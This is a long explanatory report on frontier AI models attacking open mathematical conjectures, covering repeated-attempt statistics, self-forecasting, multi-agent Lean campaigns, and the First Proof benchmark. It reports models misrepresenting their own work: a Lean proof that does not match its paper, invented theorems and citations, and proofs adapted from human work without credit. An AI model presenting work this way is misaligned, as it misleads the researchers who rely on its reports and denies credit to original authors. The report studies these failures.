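Astra found a short proof of the conjecture in problem 548, but only in one of three attempts. The conjecture, which Erdős and Vera Sós made in 1962, is that any network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. A tree is a connected network without loops.

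To prove it, Astra went through every ordering of the n points and counted each case in which the first point has a link to a later one. If the network has m links, this count is 2m(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the number of ways to order n − 1 points. Astra then used induction to show that if the network doesn't contain a particular tree with k points, the count can't exceed (k − 2)n!. So m is at most (k − 2)n/2, which proves the conjecture.

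The calculation is easy once someone has decided what to count. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five, but Astra also found it in one of three attempts. In this small sample, the difficulty of the finished proof was a poor predictor of how often Astra found it.

Astra's successes were concentrated in a few problems. It succeeded in 14 of 199 completed attempts, or 7 per cent. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, Astra should have solved about 13 conjectures rather than five. It failed on the other 63, trying 56 of them two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and the remaining seven once each. In January 2026, successes in Ivanisvili and Seven's database of attempts also clustered around the easier problems, according to The Decoder.

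All these attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved conjectures. The original run cost roughly $20,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. Because the later attempts had larger budgets and different set-ups, it is unclear how much of the improvement came simply from trying again.

The cheapest successful attempts on the five problems cost $1,586 in total, about 1/140 of the cost of the whole search. The low costs that companies report for individual successes, such as the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, are therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes its results as a selection. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had also tried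 other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each.

### What repeated failure shows

A few failures are little evidence of how often a model can solve a particular problem. At 95 per cent confidence, three failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 63 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all three times in 5 per cent of cases.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible |
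|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

If Astra's true success rate on Problem 548 is one in three, for example, two attempts will both fail 44 per cent of the time, so someone who stopped after two could easily have concluded that the conjecture was too hard for Astra.

The 172 failures are much stronger evidence about the 56 conjectures as a group than about any one of them. If Astra had a 20 per cent chance of success on every attempt, the probability of all 172 failing would be less than one in a million billion. But if it had that chance on only four of the conjectures and tried each three times, all 12 attempts would fail about 7 per cent of the time. Most of the 56 must therefore be very hard for this model at these budgets, although a few may be within its reach.

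The failures also don't show why Astra failed. It may have found a correct argument and run out of money while writing it in Lean. It gets no credit for partial results, even ones that mathematicians would value, such as a proof that the conjecture implies a famous open problem. A few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from the axioms that Lean uses.

A harness can also let a model stop too early. In the OpenFrontiers test of recently solved problems, Yao and colleagues found that the OpenAI and Anthropic models, when allowed to stop, typically did so within about four minutes, although they had three hours. When the harness kept prompting models to continue, GPT-6.1-sol went from two solutions to seven out of 40 without access to any literature, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from none to four. But GLM-5.3 went from two to none, and most of the longer Claude attempts stalled,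 with the model repeating that no progress was possible.

These failures proved to be weak evidence about whether the conjectures could be solved. Epoch AI listed 17 as solved by 29 October 2026, many through OpenAI's October release. Astra had settled five of those by 1 September and had failed at least once on each of the other 12. Only seven of the 63 conjectures it had not solved had received only one completed attempt, so it had failed at least twice on at least five of the 12.

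About one in five of the conjectures that Astra had failed to solve had a solution two months later. Epoch AI itself may have solved some of the 12 in later attempts. Astra's failures were evidence about one model with a particular harness and budget, and a different model or a longer effort could still succeed.

### Can a model predict which problems it will solve?

If a model could predict which problems it can solve, it could avoid wasting attempts on the rest. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested this in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures with its estimated probability of settling each, all at least 50%. Half were little known and half moderately well known. Over the next three weeks, it tried to settle all of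 them using web search, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

The team excluded 13 conjectures. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, and the other five were misstated, including two that the model "solved" only because their wording left out a condition. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 62 per cent, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it found nine (10 per cent).

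| Forecast chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's probability forecasts were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 per cent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The model scored 0.35, while guessing 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25 and guessing 10 per cent every time about 0.09.

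Yet the forecasts ranked the conjectures somewhat better than chance. If you picked one solved and one unsolved conjecture at random, there was a 71 per cent chance that the solved one had the higher forecast, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent for a random ranking. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75 per cent and five of the other 70.

This advantage is uncertain because it rests on only nine solutions, some of them closely related. One argument settled two conjectures, and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, the 95 per cent interval for the ranking score ran from 41 to 91 per cent, so chance could explain the advantage. They also didn't ensure that the model put the same effort into each conjecture. If it worked harder where it was more confident, the extra effort could have improved its results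 there.

The model solved 8 of the 46 little-known conjectures on the list and 1 of the 46 better-known ones, counted before the last few faulty statements were removed. One would expect this if neglect had left some easy problems open. Within the little-known half, the forecasts also ranked conjectures well, so fame alone doesn't explain why the forecasts were useful. The better-known half had only one success, which is too few to show whether the forecasts work there.

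The Lean proofs are less conclusive than those in FrontierMath Erdős. Lean's library lacks much of geometric analysis, so the proofs assume some standard geometric facts. Khaitan and colleagues also say they would need more systematic literature searches to rule out that some solutions already existed.

They say the model was overconfident because it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a proof. It gave itself an 85 per cent chance of settling a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the question to whether two quantities had the right signs, but couldn't prove that they did. On the problem where it was most confident, at 90 per cent, it ended with a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. Gowers saw the same pattern in his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. In the ten-step example, this is like moving on to the next dial without hearing the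 click that confirms the current one is right.

### Spending a budget of attempts

These results suggest using a model's forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but not to set a budget. Suppose each of the 87 attempts had cost $300. Taken literally, the forecasts imply a cost of about $490 per solution, but the actual cost would have been $2,900. The 17 conjectures with the highest forecasts would have cost about $1,300 per solution, and the other 70 would have cost $4,200 per solution.

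Following the ranking for only 17 attempts would have found four solutions, compared with about two from 17 random attempts. Anyone who could make all 87 attempts would still have tried the other 70, since they contained more than half of the solutions. This comparison is only an illustration, because Khaitan and colleagues don't establish that the ranking saves any computing.

After a failure, a solver must also choose between retrying the same problem and moving on to another. The better choice depends on how the chance of success varies across problems. Consider two lists on which a first attempt at a randomly chosen problem succeeds 5 per cent of the time. In the first, a tenth of the problems have a 50 per cent chance of success per attempt, and the rest are impossible. In the second, half have a 10 per cent chance per attempt, and the rest are impossible.

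| Failures so far on a problem | Chance that the next attempt succeeds: a few easy problems | Chance that the next attempt succeeds: many long shots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 2.6% |

When a few of the problems are easy, it is best to try every problem once before retrying any, and after three failures on a problem another attempt is unlikely to succeed. When there are many problems that are each unlikely to be solved on any one attempt, a new problem is only slightly more likely to be solved than one the model has already failed to solve, so repeated attempts remain worthwhile for someone who needs a particular problem solved.

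Epoch AI's results look more like the list with a few easy problems, since Astra solved five conjectures in at least a third of its attempts and never solved the others. But two to five attempts per conjecture would seldom reveal a small chance of success. If Astra had a 1 per cent chance of solving each of the 56 conjectures on any attempt, there would still be an 18 per cent chance that all 172 attempts would fail. The later attempts cost roughly $1,500 each, so a solution at that success rate would cost about $150,000. Many of these conjectures were solved within two months, so someone with that much to spend might do better to wait for a stronger model.

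## Long campaigns that build on partial results

A failed independent attempt leaves nothing for the next one to use. In Naskręcki's test, for example, every attempt repeated the same opening moves. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also run campaigns in which many agents, each a copy of a model with its own instructions and tools, work on one problem for days and keep what they prove. One agent proposes a plan that reduces the theorem to several lemmas. Others work on the lemmas in parallel, save every lemma that passes a check, and record failed approaches so that other agents can try different ones.

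### How agents divide a proof

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* is one of the most detailed accounts of a campaign. It describes how a team of Claude agents wrote the proof of the theorem in Lean between 7 and 17 August 2026. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s, partly with Richard Taylor.

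The agents used Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University that keeps all the statements in a shared graph. Each entry holds one statement and its proof, once an agent has found one. Lean lets an author leave a marked gap where a proof should go, so an agent can prove that lemmas A and B together imply a theorem before anyone has proved A or B. Two other agents can then work on A and B at the same time, and if the work on B fails, the proof of A is still valid. As in the earlier example of a ten-step proof, each step needs only its own short search.

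Lean can confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem, but not that they are true or any easier to prove. A plan whose only lemma restates the theorem would pass this check. A false lemma is worse, because agents may spend days trying to prove it. If a plan needs 20 lemmas and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, only about one such plan in eight has no false lemmas. If agents test the statements first and replace four out of five false ones with true ones, that rises to about two in three.

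The Claude agents usually made such a check before anyone worked on a statement, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another had made a false assumption about the coefficients of certain series. The second agent agreed and abandoned its planned proof, but noted that the statement itself might still be true. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma expected to take a few days depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. It also noticed a shortcut that worked for the one curve the proof needed, but not for the general lemma.

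The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, and two independent programs accepted it. People occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. However, the agents followed a human plan, Wiles's argument as three mathematicians later set it out, and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The run is good evidence that agents can carry out a very long plan, but it doesn't show whether they would have found one themselves.

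Claude had no plan to follow in another campaign that August. Anthropic staff asked an unreleased model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. According to Axios' *AI is changing math*, an initial run failed. The model then coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, using 31 million output tokens. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a bound that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct of the request. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work, and the Lean version passed Comparator, the checking program that Epoch AI also uses.

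### OpenAI's ten results

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 seem to have needed much less coordination. OpenAI said in the announcement, which thezvi quotes, that the tokens for finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, whereas Willison reported a cost of under $2,000 per problem. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. Thezvi thought the ten results were holding up so far.

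Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, spent a couple of years as a student on one of the ten problems. The problem is to determine how quickly two players who share quantum states become less likely to win every round of a game as they play more rounds at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance of doing so falls at a polynomial rate, and OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially. He says the new proof starts where his paper stopped and adds techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know. A month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress.

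Yuen presumes the proof is correct because a Lean version exists. He expected he could check the calculations in an afternoon and still not know why anyone would have tried this approach. OpenAI published the model's narration of its thinking, but he found it opaque on that question.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Jacobian counterexample, soon tried the ten problems with Claude Fable. Within 24 hours he reported that it had solved five, working autonomously from a generic prompt and without internet access. He thought that the two models had found essentially the same argument for only one of the five. So at least two models could solve these five problems, and several of the five had more than one solution that a model could find. But Alpöge already knew that a model could solve all ten, which OpenAI couldn't have known when it chose them.

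### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's next announcement, on 8 September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that such a singularity can form. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force acts on it, and a shrinking vortex spins ever faster while the total energy stays finite.

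The official problem allows this use of a force. Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that the proof doesn't settle the better-known question of whether a flow without a force always stays smooth.

The campaign began on 1 September, when OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other major questions. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It also gave the agents easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours.

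OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. TechSpot says the company's researchers carried these ideas between groups themselves, so it is unclear how much of the selecting they did. OpenAI also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the campaign.

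The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached a proof about 88 hours after the launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion across all the problems. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. That is thousands of times OpenAI's total for the ten August results, though a different model did the work and its true cost is unknown.

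People had already thought of using an external force to make the equations break down, an idea Scientific American credits to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge began working on it about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with help from language models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI later realised that the rumour had been about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, which hadn't solved Navier–Stokes.

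Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, so he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but at first it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Awan, OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. OpenAI's Euler result also differs from the pair's because it needs no force.

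### A paper and a Lean proof that do not match

The Navier–Stokes result came with a paper and Lean code. On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen reported that the two don't describe the same proof, although readers had assumed that the code verified the paper. The researchers argue that when a model translates a written proof into Lean, Lean's acceptance of the code may be no evidence that the written argument is correct, because the model only has to reach the same final statement and may do so with a different argument. Torres (2026) summarises their study, among others, in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

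The theorem is probably true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would explain why the Lean code doesn't match the written proof, but the written proof would still not have been formally verified. Mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the fluid breaks down therefore have to check it for errors themselves.

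The usual checks on Lean code wouldn't reveal such a mismatch. On 12 November Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the original claim in prose? Does Lean compile the file without errors? Is the result at the end really that statement, and not an altered version? And does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step? The OpenAI code could pass all four checks even if the paper contained a mistake.

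According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution on 20 November that improves on OpenAI's by not using an external force. Torres reports that Tao considers their proof readable but incomplete, so the unforced problem isn't yet settled.

### The October releases

Most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October did not come from long campaigns. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the results came from a single prompt, although one prompt can set many agents to work. Counts of the results range from 377 in that report to 706 in Understanding AI, probably because people group the manuscripts differently. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that just under half came with Lean proofs. Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet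 checked many of them for altered statements or kernel bugs.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The table shows the status of the main October claims as journalists reported it in late October and November.

| Claim | State of review |
|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function and its relatives keep a fixed distance from a certain line (the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis) | Experts are studying a 199-page paper and recognise many of its ideas |
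| Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist | Mathematicians have posted several shorter proofs |
| The Kakeya conjecture, on how small a set can be if it contains a needle in every direction, holds in all dimensions | OpenAI has released the model's output for experts to study |
| The exponential time hypothesis, which limits how fast an algorithm can solve a certain problem, is false | OpenAI has released the model's output for experts to study |
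| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as a mathematical framework | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists review it |

The Yang–Mills claim concerns another Millennium problem, but outsiders haven't seen the proof, so they can't assess it. Pagel adds a claim from 24 November that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the amount of computation grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4.

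Understanding has advanced furthest on Landau–Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical points very close to 1 where certain relatives of the zeta function would equal zero, and they would badly disrupt the expected pattern of the primes. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians simplified OpenAI's proof within a month. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who works on Erdős problems, then reduced the proof to three pages with more elementary tools.

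Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it questions when he gets stuck. A model can therefore help people understand a proof as well as find one, at least when the proof is short.

### Seventeen million lines

The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and its zeros determine how much the count of primes can differ from its expected value. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have real part 1/2. On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof. He published the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines.

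*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) outlines the parts of the argument given in the note. The argument starts from Stepanov's method, which proves a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method constructs a polynomial that vanishes many times at every point to be counted. If the polynomial has degree D and vanishes m times at each of N points, then mN is at most D, so there are at most D/m points.

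It isn't obvious what vanishing many times should mean for the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this vanishing with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetrical function that belongs to one group into a function that belongs to another. The chain's length grows in proportion to the square root of the length of the proof's sum over primes.

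Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. He says he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't name the version of Claude. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. How much compute the campaign used remains unclear.

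The formal checks went quickly. By 22 November volunteers had compiled the whole archive, and Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels had accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matches the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's community library. Some of the slowest checks were still running, but none had rejected the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it on 21 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

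The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much broader families of L-functions. The Clay Institute won't consider a prize until the proof has been published, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

Nobody can yet explain the argument from beginning to end. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of it, and he held back a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Buzzard says it is unprecedented for mathematicians to know that a proof is correct without knowing what it is. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a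 proof that its author didn't fully understand. Alpöge released no paper, so no mismatch between paper and code is possible, but readers have only the code to learn from.

### Is it more than search?

Pagel argues that brute force can't solve such problems. She compares the systems to a research team that draws on the literature, proposes a strategy, splits it into smaller claims and abandons dead ends. She is right about blind guessing. Maier puts the number of theorems and lemmas in the Riemann archive at around 819,000. A system with a 99.99 per cent chance of getting each one right that could check only the finished proof would succeed less than once in 10³⁵ runs.

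But if the same system could check every lemma separately, it would have to redo only about 82 of them. A long proof is therefore poor evidence that the system did anything beyond search, because search with frequent checks can easily produce long proofs. Search works much less well without suitable lemmas to prove, so the source of the lemmas matters more than the length of the proof.

Sceptics answer that outsiders can't tell, because the companies disclose too little about failures, compute and human help. Unusually, OpenAI named the main problems it tried in the September campaign. Its agents worked on all the open Millennium problems and had solved one by the time of the announcement. OpenAI had moved agents away from the others, though, so the campaign wasn't a fair test of those. OpenAI also reports that the successful group received ideas from other groups, but not how well any group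 did without them. The proof may have depended on this exchange, the Euler result, the newer model or simply the number of agents.

Human steering is even harder to separate from the model's contribution in the Riemann case. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge might have got nowhere with an earlier model, and so might another mathematician with the same model.

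These gaps don't affect whether a proof is valid, but they prevent anyone from estimating how often a campaign succeeds or determining which part of it mattered most. Some conclusions about the source of success are still possible. Fable's five solutions came from a generic prompt, and most of the October results came from a single prompt, which leaves less room for steering in those cases. Experts can also study the ideas in a finished proof without knowing how many attempts failed before it.

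Their findings so far point towards combinations of known ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof uses many things that people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thinks the Riemann proof has "completely different ingredients". Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. James Maynard, also of Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory and how much uses existing techniques.

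Researchers could test how much shared partial results and human planning help by giving one model the same total number of tokens in independent attempts, in a team that shares proved lemmas, and in a team that also receives a human plan. If the team sharing lemmas did much better than the independent attempts, that would show the value of keeping partial results. In Google DeepMind's test on Erdős problems, a more elaborate harness lowered the cost of the hardest solutions but added no new ones. Those problems were much easier than Navier–Stokes, where coordination may matter more.

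### Finding the right lemma

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has pointed out that finding the right lemma is often harder than proving it. A useful lemma has to be true, feasible to prove, and strong enough to help prove the theorem. It is easy to write down statements that meet two of these conditions. The theorem itself, if true, is strong enough but hard to prove, and many easy facts are true and provable but irrelevant.

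The Fermat campaign answers Litt only in part, since the major lemmas came from Wiles and his predecessors. The agents did write thousands of smaller statements and recognised when a special case would do instead of a general theorem. In the Navier–Stokes campaign, OpenAI chose the Euler equations as an easier problem and decided the solution was worth building on, but the agents had to find the remaining steps. The chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for a decisive step that a model found during a campaign, but the evidence is Alpöge's own account, and he had already chosen the general direction.

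The shared graph from the Fermat campaign suggests a way to measure this ability. By the end, the agents had proved about 30,300 statements, and the final theorem used 29,511 of them. Only about 3 per cent went unused, but the agents could see from a published proof what they would need. By contrast, in Jenne and colleagues' unresolved attempts, the lemmas that models proved were not enough to settle any of the conjectures. If OpenAI and Alpöge published the same ratio for their campaigns, along with the source of each major statement, mathematicians could see what share of the agents' lemmas each proof needed.

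## Models and experts on the same problems

When a model fails to resolve an open conjecture, human experts may be unable to resolve it either, so problems that people have already solved allow a closer comparison. In the FrontierMath team competition, people and a model worked on such problems and gave numerical answers. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, asks for written proofs of results that its contributors needed in their own work.

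### Ten questions in February

Eleven mathematicians released the first ten questions on 5 February 2026. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question had come up in one author's research, and that the author had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger papers. The team posted encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to try the questions before revealing the answers.

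The organisers tested public models, mainly GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, without follow-up prompts. OpenAI tried the questions on a model it was still training.

| | Question, in rough terms | Organisers' tests | OpenAI's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does a smooth shift of a random field from quantum theory preserve which events have probability zero? | Wrong | No claim |
| 2 | Can one choice of function keep a whole family of integrals finite and non-zero? | Wrong | Probably correct |
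| 3 | Is there a non-trivial random process whose long-run behaviour follows certain polynomials? | Wrong | No claim |
| 4 | Does an inequality hold for a way of combining two polynomials with real roots? | Wrong | Probably correct |
| 5 | Define a way to sort certain topological objects into levels, and characterise the levels | Wrong | Probably correct |
| 6 | Does every network have a large set of points that are only weakly linked to each other? | Wrong | Probably correct |
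| 7 | Can certain groups be the fundamental group of a particular kind of manifold? | Wrong | No claim |
| 8 | Can one always smooth a certain kind of faceted surface in four dimensions? | Wrong | No claim |
| 9 | Can polynomial equations detect when scale factors on a set of tensors have a simple product form? | Correct | Probably correct |
| 10 | Find an efficient way to solve a large linear system from tensor decomposition | Correct | Probably correct |

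The organisers' results come from Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, and OpenAI's list comes from The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Even the organisers' count of two successes overstates what the public models could do alone, because a nearly identical proof for question 9 already existed. An archived web page also contained a sketch of the proof for question 1, but the models couldn't fill in its gaps.

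OpenAI's six solutions aren't directly comparable with the organisers' two. The company used a stronger, unreleased model in a week-long sprint with feedback from expert mathematicians, which the rules of First Proof didn't allow. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired", and mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. The better model and the expert help probably both contributed, but nobody can separate their effects.

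The models' incorrect proofs looked complete. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) sorted the question authors' comments on these proofs into four patterns. On question 5, models cited lemmas that don't exist. On question 3, some runs replaced the specified polynomials with simpler ones and solved a different problem. On question 8, the model smoothed the surface near each corner but never checked that the pieces fitted together. On question 1, the model called a false claim "a fundamental result" and then reasoned correctly from it. Checking references would not catch this last error, since the model cited no source for the claim.

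Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model. They did not confirm any invented citations, but every proof assumed at least one essential claim without justification. Eight proofs are too few to show how common each fault is.

### Thirty-nine anonymous proofs

The organisers ran the second batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten new problems. Each problem already had a human proof, unpublished and at most eight pages long. Every system had to use publicly available models and finish within 24 hours, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were university harnesses: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus (Princeton).

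ProofCouncil lost its answer to problem 6 when OpenAI's servers returned repeated errors, which left 39 submissions. About thirty experts graded them in double-blind review, with two or three referees per submission. A submission passed if the editors judged that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Poor writing or missing citations alone could not make a correct proof fail.

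ProofCouncil passed on six problems, Moonshot and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one. Momus's developers say timeouts corrupted some of its runs, so its score may understate what its method can do. Seven problems received at least one pass.

| | Subject | Effort reported by the contributors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definability in infinite structures | Several days | 3 of 4 |
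| 2 | Möbius bands built from triangles | About four years, on and off, for an earlier related theorem | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | The chance that a random weighted sum reaches its mean | No time given | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | Maps between four-dimensional boxes | Two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | The long-run state of a random heat equation | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 | Lattices built from trees | Four to five months, for the larger project | 2 of 3 |
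| 7 | The shape of a space built from crossing curves | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8 | Duality for tropical linear spaces | No time given | 0 of 4 |
| 9 | Coefficients in algebraic combinatorics | No time given | 3 of 4 |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras built from graphs | Two to three weeks, for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

The time people spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the models could solve it. Problem 6 came out of months of work by two mathematicians, yet ChatGPT and Moonshot both produced essentially flawless proofs. Problem 4 took Larry Guth of MIT the equivalent of three or four working days, but no system came close to solving it. ChatGPT invented a theorem that closely matched the one it had to prove, attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers and deduced the answer from it.

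Similarity to published work explains the results better. In 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band. Problem 2 was to find the same limit for a strip made of triangles that can change shape in certain ways. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. All three successful systems adapted his proof. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature in subject or in the ideas they needed, but she wasn't sure they were harder (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

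Problem 3 fits poorly with the view that models' advantage comes from breadth of knowledge. It concerns weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich noticed a link to a conjecture in combinatorics about how many groups of k numbers from a list have a non-negative sum. They used a known partial result on that conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They regarded the link as the main novelty and wrote that spotting it takes wide knowledge.

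None of the four systems found the link. ProofCouncil passed with a different partial answer, which covers p = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and p = 2/k for whole numbers k ≥ 6. The referees thought the second family was new. The contributors' answer is also partial, and each side proved something the other missed.

Problem 7, the only one that all four systems solved, has a counterexample. Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove that the spaces in the problem have a certain property, but found a counterexample immediately once they looked for one. On problem 5, ProofCouncil used a different estimate from the human argument and obtained a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called its proof essentially flawless.

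### Missing credit and missing steps

Referees found missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 submissions. In the worst case, problem 2, ProofCouncil reworked parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, down to the labels in his diagrams, without citing it. Moonshot cited two older papers on Möbius bands but not his, and ChatGPT cited him only for the half of the problem where it had borrowed less. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human submission like this would have been flagged for plagiarism. These omissions also make a solution look more original than it is to readers who don't know the literature.

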